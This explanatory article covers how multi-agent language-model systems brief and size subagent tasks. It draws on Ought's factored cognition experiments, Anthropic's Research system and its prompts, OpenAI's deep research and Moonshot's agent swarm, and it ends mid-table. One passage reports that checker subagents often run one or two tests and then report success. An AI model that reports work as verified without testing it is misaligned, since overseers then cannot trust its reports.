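# How production multi-agent language-model systems size and brief their subtasks

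## What an orchestrator hands to a subagent

A multi-agent language-model system is software in which one instance of a language model, called the orchestrator, splits a job into parts, gives the parts to other instances, called subagents, and combines the results. The orchestrator starts each subagent for one part of the job and writes it a new set of instructions, called the brief. Builders also call the orchestrator a lead agent, main agent, manager or supervisor, and a subagent a worker, executor, helper or child. The best-documented systems do research on the web or write computer programs.

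Subagents often start with little besides the orchestrator's brief, so their results depend a good deal on how much work the orchestrator delegates at once and how much it explains.

### Agents and context windows

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called the harness, gives it tools such as web search or a command line and runs it in a loop. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes the company's Research product, defines agents similarly. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the loop for their own open-source agent framework. The model writes a thought about where the task stands, then an action, which is a tool call. The harness runs the tool and appends the result as an observation, which the model reads before writing its next thought. The loop ends when the model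 judges the task complete or cannot continue.

The harness can matter a lot even when the model stays the same. Zhu and colleagues cite a LangChain comparison in which task completion on the Terminal Bench 2.0 benchmark rose from 52.8% to 66.5% when only the harness changed. LangChain makes agent software, so it has a stake in the result.

All the thoughts, calls and results accumulate in the context window, the text that a model instance can take into account at once. The window has a fixed size, measured in tokens, which are fragments slightly shorter than an English word on average. When it fills, the harness can cut the oldest text, or a model can replace the full history with a summary. Zhu and colleagues point out that either method may silently delete a condition that the user set at the start and that still applies.

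Splitting a job across several windows saves time, since five subagents can search at once. It also saves room in the orchestrator's window. If five subagents each read a long document and send back a paragraph, that window grows by five paragraphs instead of five documents. Builders also believe that a model's work gets worse as its window fills, well before the window is full. Zhu and colleagues state this without qualification and blame the stale and irrelevant text that accumulates in a long history. They cite a 2024 study in which Liu and colleagues found that models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long context. The study is decent evidence that the effect existed, but weak evidence of how strong it is in current models.

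### One delegation from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a buyer at a factory uses a research assistant of this type. Early in the conversation, she mentions that her firm never pays in advance. Later, she asks which of four suppliers can deliver steel tubing before March, and at what price.

The orchestrator reads the request with the whole conversation in its window. It splits the job by supplier and writes four briefs. One might read, "Find this supplier's price per metre for 40 mm steel tubing and its earliest delivery date, and give a link for each." The harness then starts four subagents, each in a fresh window. Each subagent runs its own loop of searches and page reads, perhaps a dozen, and writes a final message with a price, a date and two links. The orchestrator receives only that final message, not the rest of the subagent's trace (the full record of its messages, tool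 calls and results). It then combines the four messages into an answer for the buyer.

Information can be lost both when the orchestrator briefs a subagent and when the subagent reports back. The orchestrator left the rule about advance payment out of the brief, so the subagent may report a good price from a supplier who wants full payment up front, with nothing in its context window to show that this is a problem. The subagent might also pass on a price from a supplier's page without mentioning that it applies only to orders above ten tonnes.

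The orchestrator might repair the omission from the brief, because it still has the payment rule in its context window and can send a subagent back to ask about terms. It is much less likely to recover the minimum order, because that fact appears only in a trace it never reads and the message it received looks complete.

### Measuring the size of a subtask

Builders report subtask size in different units that cannot be converted into one another. Tool calls are the actions a subagent takes. Token counts measure the text it reads and writes, though some published figures are billing totals, which count the same text again each time the harness sends the context window back to the model. Running time is the elapsed time between the brief and the final message. Share of the product is the fraction of the finished report or program that the subtask produces.

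Suppose the factory buyer now wants a ten-page report, and the orchestrator assigns two subtasks. One subagent reads three long contracts and drafts five pages on delivery terms. Another looks up the price of tubing in forty slow web shops and calculates the average, which fills one line of the report.

| Measure | Contracts | Web shops |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 3 | 40 |
| Tokens | 160,000 | 45,000 |
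| Running time | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Share of the report | half | one line |

The web shops subtask is larger by tool calls and running time, while the contracts subtask is larger by tokens and share of the product. Saying that a system "delegates small tasks" therefore means little without the unit. None of the four units measures how much background a subtask needs. A one-line change to a program is tiny by every measure in the table but may be impossible to get right without understanding the whole program.

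### Four routes for context

The orchestrator could have given the subagents the buyer's payment rule in the brief. That takes one sentence, but the orchestrator has to include it every time. The firm could also have put the rule in standing context, which a subagent receives without the orchestrator writing it: the builder's system prompt, the tool descriptions, and any instruction files that the harness loads automatically. Standing context is dependable for rules that always hold, but it can't supply information that has only just come up.

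A shared workspace is a set of files that the orchestrator and several subagents can all read or change. The orchestrator could have saved the buyer's conditions in a notes file there and named the file in each brief. This keeps briefs short and lets subagents share far more than fits in a final message, but a subagent has to open the right file, and two subagents may change the same one. The last option is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation instead of a fresh context. Some coding products offer forks. A fork would have had the payment rule without anyone deciding to include it. But it would also have had the rest of the conversation, which gives up some of the free context space and the clean start that made splitting the task attractive.

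### The factored cognition hypothesis

The first people to test how little a worker needs to be told used human workers, before these products existed. Ought, a non-profit research lab, was studying the question by 2018 under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small, mostly context-free contributions from individuals who don't know the big picture. In its thought experiment, you have 15 minutes at a computer and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock but answers you instantly, and each has 100 assistants of its own, and so on down. The question is which tasks, if any, would still be out of reach.

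Ought wanted to train machine-learning systems on human deliberation, and the only concrete way it knew to record deliberation was as explicit actions in narrow contexts.

The pieces have to be self-contained, which Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, define strictly as solvable without knowledge of the broader task. If the task is a hard physics problem, someone who has never seen the problem should be able to solve a piece of it without knowing that it concerns physics. Multiplication is the easy case, because people can answer each part without knowing what the number is for. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 sends out 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019 as separate questions, then a third question to add up the results.

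These texts set tight limits. The taxonomy gives each worker 15 minutes for a short task. In Mosaic, a web app described in Ought (2018), a progress report on the first experiments, participants generally had 90 seconds for each workspace (a page with one question and room for notes and sub-questions). In a second experiment, Relay, each person had ten minutes. The same report proposes limiting text instead of time, to at most 400 characters in and 400 out, about seventy words each way.

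Minutes are a doubtful measure of subtask size for language models, since a model can read in seconds what takes a person an hour. The limit on text applies better to models, as does the requirement that a subtask be solvable by someone who knows nothing about the rest of the task.

Ought also foresaw versions of the routes described above. In its taxonomy, a worker can pass on a pointer to a whole book instead of the text, much as a brief today can name a file. A worker can also send several different follow-up questions to the same earlier state of another worker, which comes close to a fork. A harness can do this by copying a model's context word for word, but Ought was working with people, whose state of mind can't be saved and resumed twice. Its workaround was to show the written workspace to somebody new and accept the loss of whatever the first person had in their head.

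### What happened when people tried it

For Mosaic, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Nearly all the sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split into pieces, and the groups finished only a few of those they attempted. Ought thought its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time. It provisionally concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and warned that the experiments had probably not reached the central difficulty.

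Relay, which ran from September to November 2018, was looser. The first player received a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, and worked on it in a shared document and code editor. After ten minutes the next player took over both, having seen none of the work until then. Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 programmers started 40 problems this way and solved four. This result is less damning than it sounds, because the players spent 48 hours in total, little more than an hour per problem, and a lone player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for one. Many chains also stopped early. Goldhaber, who led the project, declined to draw a general conclusion because the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software might each explain the result.

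One player recalled spending the entire ten minutes on some problems reading what others had tried, and said that progress came most easily when the notes included a clear next step. A fast test for prime numbers, for example, took ten minutes and required no understanding of the full problem. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a one-line bug survived to the last player because the program had grown too large for anyone to find the fault in ten minutes. Those players had a shared workspace with everything in it, but not enough time to absorb it.

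A later experiment tested narrow views more directly. Ought (2020) had experts read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, with supporting subclaims and short quotes. Another expert added quotes in rebuttal. Each judge then assessed one step of the argument without seeing the others, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed. Judges who saw a bare claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument and the scoring rule that best suited the data, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the results, and under another plausible rule accuracy fell from 69% to 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

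One false claim, in simplified form, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes were genuine. The reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film a movie about "slumming brats", but meant immature adults in their twenties. The evidence for that was scattered through the review, such as the fact that one of the group is a college graduate. In cases like this, Ought put the probability of the claim above 60% for a reader of the quote alone and below 10% for a reader of the whole text. Sometimes a quote of 300 characters instead of 200 would have corrected the impression. In other cases, the necessary context was spread across an entire review of perhaps 5,000 characters, so no short extract would have been enough.

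This is the human equivalent of a brief that misleads without containing anything false. Being more careful doesn't reliably fix this, because the judge has to notice that something is missing. Ought reviewed nine false claims that had got past its judges under a middling scoring rule, and found that in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

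## Anthropic's Research system

Research is a feature of Anthropic's Claude assistant that searches the web, a user's Google Workspace and other connected services, and then writes a report with citations. Anthropic published a description of its design, with example prompts, on 13 June 2025. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote that he hadn't seen anything else on multi-agent design "anywhere near this practical". All the performance figures come from Anthropic itself.

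### From query to report

The orchestrator plans how to approach the user's query and saves the plan to memory outside its context window, because the harness truncates the window once it passes 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at once. Each one searches, assesses what it has found and searches again before returning its findings. The orchestrator reads these and decides whether to start more subagents, change its strategy or stop. When it has enough information, a separate citation agent uses the source documents to attach citations to the report's claims.

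The orchestrator waits for every subagent in a set to finish before it continues. Anthropic says this simplifies coordination, but one slow search can hold up the whole system, the orchestrator can't correct a subagent partway through, and the subagents can't coordinate with each other. A subagent with a vague instruction can't ask for clarification, so it has to guess. The orchestrator can discover a wrong guess only when the findings come back, and fixing it takes another round.

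There was a reason to keep the subagents apart, though. In early versions, agents distracted each other with excessive updates.

### How much work each subagent gets

Those early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries, and some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic found that agents struggle to judge how much effort a question needs, so it added rules about effort to the prompts. The totals in the last column are derived from Anthropic's figures.

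| Type of query | Agents | Tool calls each | Total tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 | 10–15 | 20–60 |
| Complex research | more than 10 | no figure | 110–165 for 11 agents at 10–15 each |

Even if each of the 50 subagents had made only three calls, a simple query would have taken 150 calls, at least fifteen times what the rules now allow.

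The total number of calls grows greatly from the top row to the bottom, but each subtask grows very little. A subagent working on a comparison gets 10 to 15 calls, against 3 to 10 for a lone agent looking up a fact. Research handles bigger questions mostly by adding subagents.

A subtask of 10 to 15 tool calls also runs quickly. Anthropic has subagents make three or more calls at once, so the whole subtask may take only four or five rounds of searching and reading. Running tool calls and subagents in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. That figure is relative to Anthropic's own early agents, which searched one step at a time, so it doesn't show that several agents finish sooner than one well-designed agent would.

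### The semiconductor brief

At first, Anthropic let the orchestrator write briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In the example it gives, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The brief gave no date, so each subagent had to guess which shortage the user meant, and 2021 was a reasonable guess. The brief also didn't mention the other subagents. Two of them guessed 2025 and duplicated each other's work, and neither could detect the overlap because neither had access to the other's context window.

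Adding "in 2025" would have fixed the misreading but worsened the duplication, because all three subagents would then have studied 2025. To prevent duplication, the orchestrator has to decide what each subagent will cover before it writes any briefs, and then include that division of work in each brief.

Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries. Suppose the user buys components for a maker of medical devices and wants to know whether the shortage is over. The orchestrator might split this into the history since 2021, present supply, and new factories. A repaired brief for present supply might read as follows (an invented illustration, not Anthropic's text):

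> Find out which kinds of chip are in short supply as of June 2025 and how long buyers wait for each. The user buys components for a medical-device maker and is deciding whether to order early. Return a table of at most ten rows: kind of chip, waiting time in weeks, date of the figure, and link. Search the web and open the full pages. Start with the latest quarterly reports from chip makers and distributors, and skip articles that only repeat other people's figures. Leave out the 2021 car-chip crisis and new factories, which other subagents are covering. Stop after about 12 tool calls.

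| Element | In the repaired brief | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Shortages and waiting times as of June 2025 | Researching the 2021 crisis |
| Output format | Ten rows, with weeks, dates and links | Findings that the orchestrator can't compare or check |
| Tools and sources | Full pages, quarterly reports first | Missing the best evidence, or relying on copied figures |
| Boundaries | No 2021 crisis, no factories, about 12 calls | Repeating another subagent's work, or searching without end |

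The objective and the boundaries deal with the two errors in the semiconductor case. The guidance on sources deals with a problem that human testers noticed: early agents consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank high in search results, over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts, which helped. Choosing the right tool can matter even more, because an agent that searches the web for something that is only in a company's Slack messages will never find it.

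The output format helps keep details from being lost when a subagent reports back to the orchestrator. In the steel tubing example, a subagent could report a price and leave out the minimum order. Here, a date column makes it harder for a subagent to pass on an old waiting time as a current one. This only partly works, because the orchestrator has to identify in advance which details might go missing.

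One sentence in the repaired brief, about who the user is and what they have to decide, belongs to none of the four elements. With that background, a subagent can put the chips used in medical devices at the top of its ten rows. The factory buyer's rule against paying in advance was the same kind of background, and an orchestrator could fill in all four elements and still leave it out.

Course slides from UT Austin teach the four elements as a "four-field contract", and include a budget and a stopping rule under boundaries. In the example, a subagent must find out why a schedule PDF is out of date. It must return the cause, the line of a file that proves it and one minimal fix, without editing any files. It may search two folders, and it stops after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes. The brief is very short but probably sufficient, because the subagent can find the rest of what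 it needs in the files.

### What the published prompts require

Anthropic published example prompts from its Research system in its cookbook, a public collection of sample code. Anthropic calls them examples, so the wording in the live product may have differed. ArthurChiao (2025), a blogger who translated Anthropic's post into Chinese as *Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的*, archived a copy of the prompts for the orchestrator, subagents and citation agent.

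The orchestrator's prompt has a longer list than the four elements. As appropriate, a brief should include:

- a specific objective, ideally only one
- the expected output format
- relevant background on the user's question, and how the subagent should contribute to the plan
- key questions to answer
- starting points, a definition of a reliable source for this task, and sources to avoid
- the tools to use
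- precise limits on scope, if needed

Background on the user is therefore included. The prompt sets no limit on length. It requires "extremely detailed, specific, and clear instructions", but elsewhere it tells the orchestrator to describe everything needed "in the fewest words possible". The orchestrator can do both only if it can tell what a subagent needs, and the problem with the semiconductor brief was that it misjudged this.

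Anthropic included an example of a good brief in the prompt, also about semiconductors. It is about 165 words long, compared with four in the failed version, and nearly three times the 400-character limit that Ought once proposed for its human workers. The task is to report the state of the supply chain crisis as of 2025. The brief lists three chip makers, three industry analysts and five governments to check, gives original sources priority over news aggregators, and specifies a dense report with dates and numbers.

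The date would have prevented the 2021 misreading. But the model brief doesn't describe what other subagents are doing or exclude any topic, so it would prevent duplication only if the other briefs were clearly different. It also doesn't mention the user. It reads like a brief for one subagent covering the whole subject. That is a very large subtask under the effort rules, since opening one page for each of the eleven named companies, analysts and governments would take eleven tool calls, before any searching.

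The subagent's own prompt contains context and instructions that apply to every task. It gives the date and explains that the subagent is part of a team with a lead agent. It recommends search queries of under five words, because longer ones return fewer results, and warns against mistaking predictions for events. If the subagent can't reconcile two sources, it should report the conflict and let the lead agent resolve it. If it picked one source without saying so, the lead agent would have no sign of a problem. The prompt also tells the subagent never to use a particular tool for judging sources, because the tool is broken.

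The user's original question isn't part of this standing prompt. A subagent learns about it only through whatever the orchestrator chose to write.

Anthropic built an agent that tried out a badly described tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. This is one of the few measurements in the post of the effect of better instructions, although it concerns a tool description rather than a subtask brief.

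The prompts are less consistent about subtask size than the effort rules suggest. The subagent's prompt sets a budget of under five tool calls for simple tasks and up to 15 for the hardest, but a few paragraphs later it sets a minimum of five and a recommended maximum of ten. The harness terminates the subagent at 20 calls. The orchestrator's prompt sets a default of three subagents, with 5 to 10 for the most complex queries and a maximum of 20, whereas the post gives a figure of more than 10 for complex research. At the upper limits, the subagents could make almost 400 calls in total.

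Anthropic's prompt also discourages very small subtasks: "Prefer fewer, more capable subagents over many overly narrow ones." Every extra subagent adds overhead. In ArthurChiao's copy, one example asks for the birthplaces and ages of the Fortune 500 chief executives, and the suggested split is ten subagents with 50 executives each. Each subagent must then find 100 facts, a tenth of the answer, in fewer than 20 tool calls, so it can succeed only if it finds pages that list many executives together. A worker who received one executive at a time, as in Ought's strictest designs, would have no reason to look for such pages.

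The orchestrator is not allowed to delegate the final report. The writer needs the user's query and all the findings to decide what matters, and only the orchestrator has both.

Anthropic does delegate adding citations, to an agent that receives the finished text and the sources and must return the text unchanged except for the citations. The harness compares the two versions and rejects the result if anything else differs. This is about as close as Research gets to the self-contained task of factored cognition, because the agent can check a claim against a source without knowing why the user asked, and a simple program can catch one important kind of mistake.

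### What the performance figures can't separate

Anthropic reports that a system with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. Sonnet 4 is the cheaper and generally weaker model, so the gain can't come from using better models. But Anthropic doesn't give the two scores. If the 90.2% is a relative gain, it could be a rise from 10 points to 19 or from 50 to 95.

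Anthropic gives the example of a request to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Few tasks are easier to divide, because the companies are known in advance, each board can be looked up independently, and the orchestrator can write almost the same brief for every subtask.

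The figures also mix the effect of dividing the work with the effect of using more tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so going from one agent to several multiplies token use by nearly four. These are averages, and the ratio in the evaluation may have been different. Anthropic doesn't report how a single agent performs with four times as many tokens, which might have closed much of the gap or none of it.

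Anthropic analyzed performance on BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

Good briefs may matter for more than the remaining 5%, because they can also affect token use. A subagent with a clear brief may use more tokens because it keeps finding useful leads, while one with a vague brief may use just as many repeating another subagent's searches. Both count as token use, and the analysis has no separate measure of how well the orchestrator divided the work. The correlation also doesn't prove that the extra tokens caused the better results.

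Dividing the work among subagents may also let the system use more tokens, since five subagents have five context windows. Anthropic similarly says that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". The choice of model also matters, since upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

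Two experiments would help settle the matter. One would give a single agent as many tokens as the whole team, with some way of managing a full window. The other would keep the team and its budget fixed and vary only how detailed the briefs are. Anthropic describes the semiconductor case, which bears on the second experiment, but gives no scores from before and after the fix. It also says that changing a prompt early in development might raise a success rate from 30% to 80%, but this illustrates how large such effects can be and isn't a result for briefs.

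The story is still decent evidence that vague briefs cause duplicated work, because Anthropic's engineers could watch it happen step by step in simulations that used the system's exact prompts and tools. They also saw errors that had little to do with briefs, such as agents that kept going after finding enough, wrote overlong search queries or picked the wrong tool. When users complained that agents missed obvious information, Anthropic couldn't tell why until it recorded full traces in production. A fact could be missing from the final report because of a bad brief, a bad search or a failed tool, and it's impossible to tell which from the report alone.

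In a more recent comparison, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5, acting as a planner for cheaper Sonnet 5 workers, achieved 96% of its solo performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. Delegation saved money with a small loss of quality, whereas in the 2025 system it increased cost and greatly improved quality. This comparison has a similar gap because it lacks a score for Sonnet 5 working alone, so we can't tell how much Fable 5's planning and briefing contributed.

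### Where to draw the boundaries

Even in June 2025, Anthropic recommended the design only for some kinds of work. It advised against it where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and gave most coding as an example. (Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, had published a post against multi-agent designs the day before.)

Anthropic's later general guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, is more cautious. It reports that some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better prompts for a single agent worked just as well. In Anthropic's testing, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, which is consistent with the factor of nearly four from 2025. The extra tokens are used for copying context to several agents, sending messages between them and summarizing work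 for hand-offs. According to the guide, multi-agent systems also often take longer overall than a single agent, and the main benefit of working in parallel is thoroughness.

Anthropic sees three good reasons to split work. Subtasks may be able to run in parallel, as in Research. An agent may have so many tools, often 20 or more, that it chooses poorly among them. Or a subtask may produce a lot of text that the rest of the job doesn't need. As an example of the last, the guide describes a customer support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a fault. The order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens, but a subagent can read it and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

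The sample code for that subagent gives it a one-line brief to provide the "essential details" of an order. The brief doesn't include the customer's complaint, so the subagent can't reliably identify which details are essential. It returns the order's status and date, which are often enough. But if the history also shows that the customer received a replacement part last month, nothing in the brief prompts the subagent to report it, and the orchestrator won't request a detail it hasn't seen. The guide's sample code for parallel research has a similar weakness, because its brief is just the word "Research" followed by the topic, almost exactly the form that failed for semiconductors. These are short demonstrations, not production prompts, but a developer who copied them would end up with the same problem.

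Anthropic advises developers to divide work by the context it requires rather than by the type of work. Many teams instead have one agent write a feature, another write the tests and a third review the code. The testing agent then lacks the reasons for the coding agent's choices, and each hand-off loses some context. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic recommends having the agent that writes a feature also write its tests, because it already has the context.

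| Good places to divide | Bad places to divide |
|---|---|
| Research on separate topics, such as markets in Asia and markets in Europe | Planning, building and testing the same feature |
| Software components with an agreed interface | Components that need constant back-and-forth |
| Checking a product from the outside | Work in which agents must keep updating each other |

Anthropic recommends using a subagent to check finished work, though this seems to break the rule against dividing tasks by type of work. The checker needs very little context: the product, the criteria for success and the tools to test it. The citation agent in Research works for much the same reason.

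The usual failure of such checkers is to run one or two tests, see them pass and report success. Anthropic recommends instructing the checker to run the full test suite and report every failure, because "make sure it works" leaves it to decide how much testing is enough. Anthropic also suggests telling the checker to try inputs that ought to fail.

Anthropic's 2025 post also suggests that subagents save long outputs, such as code or reports, to files and send the orchestrator only a reference. This avoids losing information in a summary. However, the orchestrator has to open the file when a detail matters, which uses up some of the context window that the subagent was supposed to save.

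### Advice to use fewer subagents

Anthropic has grown more sceptical of subagents since then, at least for ordinary business software, partly because models have improved. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do by itself, and that these assumptions go out of date. The effort rules in Research are a likely example. Anthropic wrote them because its agents in 2025 couldn't judge how much work a question needed, and a newer model might do better without them.

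In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommended replacing some subagents with a single agent that loads context and tools only when it needs them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, says the advice is aimed at systems that resemble a company's organisation chart, with one subagent for invoices, another for shipping and another for returns, each built by a different team. Hand-offs between them lose detail, and each team tests only its own part, so nobody measures the overall result. In Anthropic's customer projects, the single agent was often better than a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, and usually cheaper and faster. One customer found that its single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent version. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic doesn't name the customers, so outsiders can't check the claim.

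This advice doesn't obviously apply to Research, where two subagents can look up the boards of different companies without needing each other's context. In a business system, a customer's return may involve the invoice, the shipment and the refund at once, so the subagents repeatedly need to share context.

Anthropic still uses large teams of agents. In November 2026, it reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a shared database. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, which makes the work unusually easy to divide. The statement of a lemma, together with its definitions, specifies exactly what an agent has to prove, and the computer can reject a wrong proof regardless of how the lemma will be used. A brief for research on the semiconductor shortage can't be nearly as exact.

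## Other deep-research products

OpenAI launched a product called deep research in February 2025, four months before Anthropic described Research. With both, a user asks a question and gets back a long report with citations. But *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025), a paper on training such agents, classes OpenAI's product as a single-agent system, along with Kimi-Researcher from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot has since built an orchestrator that can start hundreds of subagents.

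### OpenAI's single researcher

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* says the company trained the model with end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. "End-to-end" means the training targets the result of the whole job instead of treating each stage separately. OpenAI's *Deep research* system card adds that some training tasks had a known correct answer, that others were open-ended and had a marking scheme, and that another model graded the responses.

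The trained model still splits a question into parts. According to OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API*, it plans sub-questions, runs searches and code, and writes the final response itself. But it doesn't have to explain the sub-questions to another model. If it looks up a price for the factory buyer and sees that the price applies only to orders above ten tonnes, it doesn't need to pass that condition on, because it will write the report itself. The drawback is that everything it reads has to pass through one context window.

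Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, discussed its design in an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital three weeks after the launch. They argued that training directly for the desired outcome gives much better results than trying to "glue together models that are not optimized end-to-end". This is a reasonable argument against connecting untrained parts, though they had a product to promote. It doesn't rule out subagents, since a company could also train an orchestrator to delegate.

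When a system uses one researcher, the subtask is the whole report. OpenAI tells developers that its deep-research model can use hundreds of sources and take tens of minutes, and it lets them cap total tool calls to control cost and time. By contrast, a subagent in Anthropic's Research gets 10 to 15 calls for a comparison question.

### The rewritten prompt as a brief

OpenAI's *Deep research* guide for developers describes a three-step process in which ChatGPT prepares a brief even though only one model does the research. First, an intermediate model such as GPT-4.1 asks the user about goals, preferences and constraints. That model or a similar one then combines the original question and the answers into a longer, more detailed prompt. Finally, the research model starts work from this prompt.

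The clarifying questions can supply information that no orchestrator could have included in a brief. If the factory buyer had never mentioned her firm's rule against paying in advance, Anthropic's orchestrator could not have passed it on, but she would have mentioned it if asked about payment terms. One question about dates would also have helped the early Anthropic agents that had to guess which semiconductor shortage the user meant.

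These questions come before any search, though, so they can cover only the problems that the intermediate model predicts. It may not ask how much tubing the buyer needs, for example, because no search has yet found a supplier with a minimum order.

The rewriting step can also introduce errors. If the buyer asks for "the best supplier" and the intermediate model rewrites this as "the supplier with the lowest price per metre", the research model has no obvious way to detect the change. OpenAI describes sending only the expanded prompt to the research model, so the user's own words reach it only if the rewrite keeps them.

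Developers who use the model through OpenAI's API don't get the first two steps, clarification and rewriting. OpenAI warns them that the research model expects a complete prompt and won't ask for missing information, so they are responsible for the brief. They can build these steps themselves, or skip them if the prompt is already detailed enough.

| System | Who writes the brief | What one brief covers | Do the user's own words reach the searcher? |
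|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Research | The orchestrator | One part of the question | Only those the orchestrator includes |
| Deep research in ChatGPT, as in the developer guide | An intermediate model, after questioning the user | The whole question | Only those the rewriting keeps |
| Deep research through the API | The developer | The whole question | Yes, if the developer passes them on unchanged |

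OpenAI has since given users more control over the brief. According to its help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may still ask clarifying questions, but it also proposes a research plan that the user can edit before the search begins. The buyer could see "lowest price per metre" in the plan and correct it. Since an update in February 2026, users can also follow the research as it runs and interrupt it with new instructions or sources. This partly solves the problem of questions that arise only during the search, but the user has to be watching and notice them.

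OpenAI also teaches users to write better briefs. Its training page *Deep research* (2025) recommends stating the goal, scope, timeframe and output format, and then choosing sources. These are close to the four elements that Anthropic requires in a brief. OpenAI asks the user to provide them; the user knows most about the purpose of the research but may know little about what the model needs to be told.

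It's less clear whether one agent still does the whole search. The single-agent classification dates from 2025, when the feature ran on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI later moved it to GPT-5.2 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*). OpenAI now refers only to "the latest models" on the help page and doesn't specify there how many agents carry out the plan. OpenAI announced in the 16 October 2026 entry of its *ChatGPT release notes* that GPT-6 Pro can run several agents on different parts of a task, and that users can open each completed task to see what the agent did. The entry concerns GPT-6 Pro in ordinary chats and doesn't mention deep research.

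### Moonshot's agent swarm

Moonshot's Agent Swarm is an orchestrator that creates subagents as needed and runs them in parallel. Zhang's survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), gives the limits Moonshot has reported for two of its Kimi models. The last column is derived from those limits.

| Model | Subagents, up to | Steps or tool calls, up to | Average per subagent |
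|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 1,500 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 300 | 4,000 | about 13 |

From one model to the next, the number of subagents tripled while the average number of steps per subagent fell slightly. Both averages are close to what a subagent gets for a comparison question in Anthropic's Research. Little can be concluded from this match, because Moonshot's figures are maximums, some of the steps may belong to the orchestrator, and an average of 15 could come from one subagent with 100 steps and many with five. Zhang also warns that nobody has independently reproduced Moonshot's figures.

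Anthropic wrote rules into its orchestrator's prompt for how many subagents to start. Moonshot trained its orchestrator to make that decision, using a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. Zhang considers this the clearest public example of a company training a model to orchestrate. In the survey's terms, a reward for orchestration targets properties of the whole system, such as how much time parallel work saves, whether the orchestrator split the job correctly, and how well it combined the results.

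Training a model to write good briefs is difficult. Suppose a swarm of 100 subagents answers a question and scores 80%. One of the briefs omitted a date, but the score doesn't show which one, or whether the omission mattered. If the training method gives every decision equal credit, it reinforces the bad brief nearly as much as the good ones. The score also doesn't show whether the orchestrator should have started a particular subagent at all, because there is no record of how the run would have gone without it.

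A better method would replace one message, run the rest again and compare the scores. Of the 84 works in Zhang's survey, only two attach a training signal to individual messages, and only one of these estimates what would have happened with a different message. Zhang chose the works by hand, and some don't involve training, so these numbers can't represent the whole field. They do suggest that researchers have paid more attention to training agents and roles than to training the wording of messages between agents.

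### SwarmBench

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems, 50 for each of eight tasks. They wanted to measure only delegation, so they prevented the orchestrator from using tools or answering questions itself, and hid part of the task's context from it. For each subagent, the orchestrator wrote a role and a subtask, and chose a model from the same six, mostly small, that every orchestrator was given.

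In the table below, the first three score columns are for models acting as orchestrators. The last is for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the six subagent models, doing the whole task alone. All scores are out of 100, but each task has its own scoring method.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 alone |
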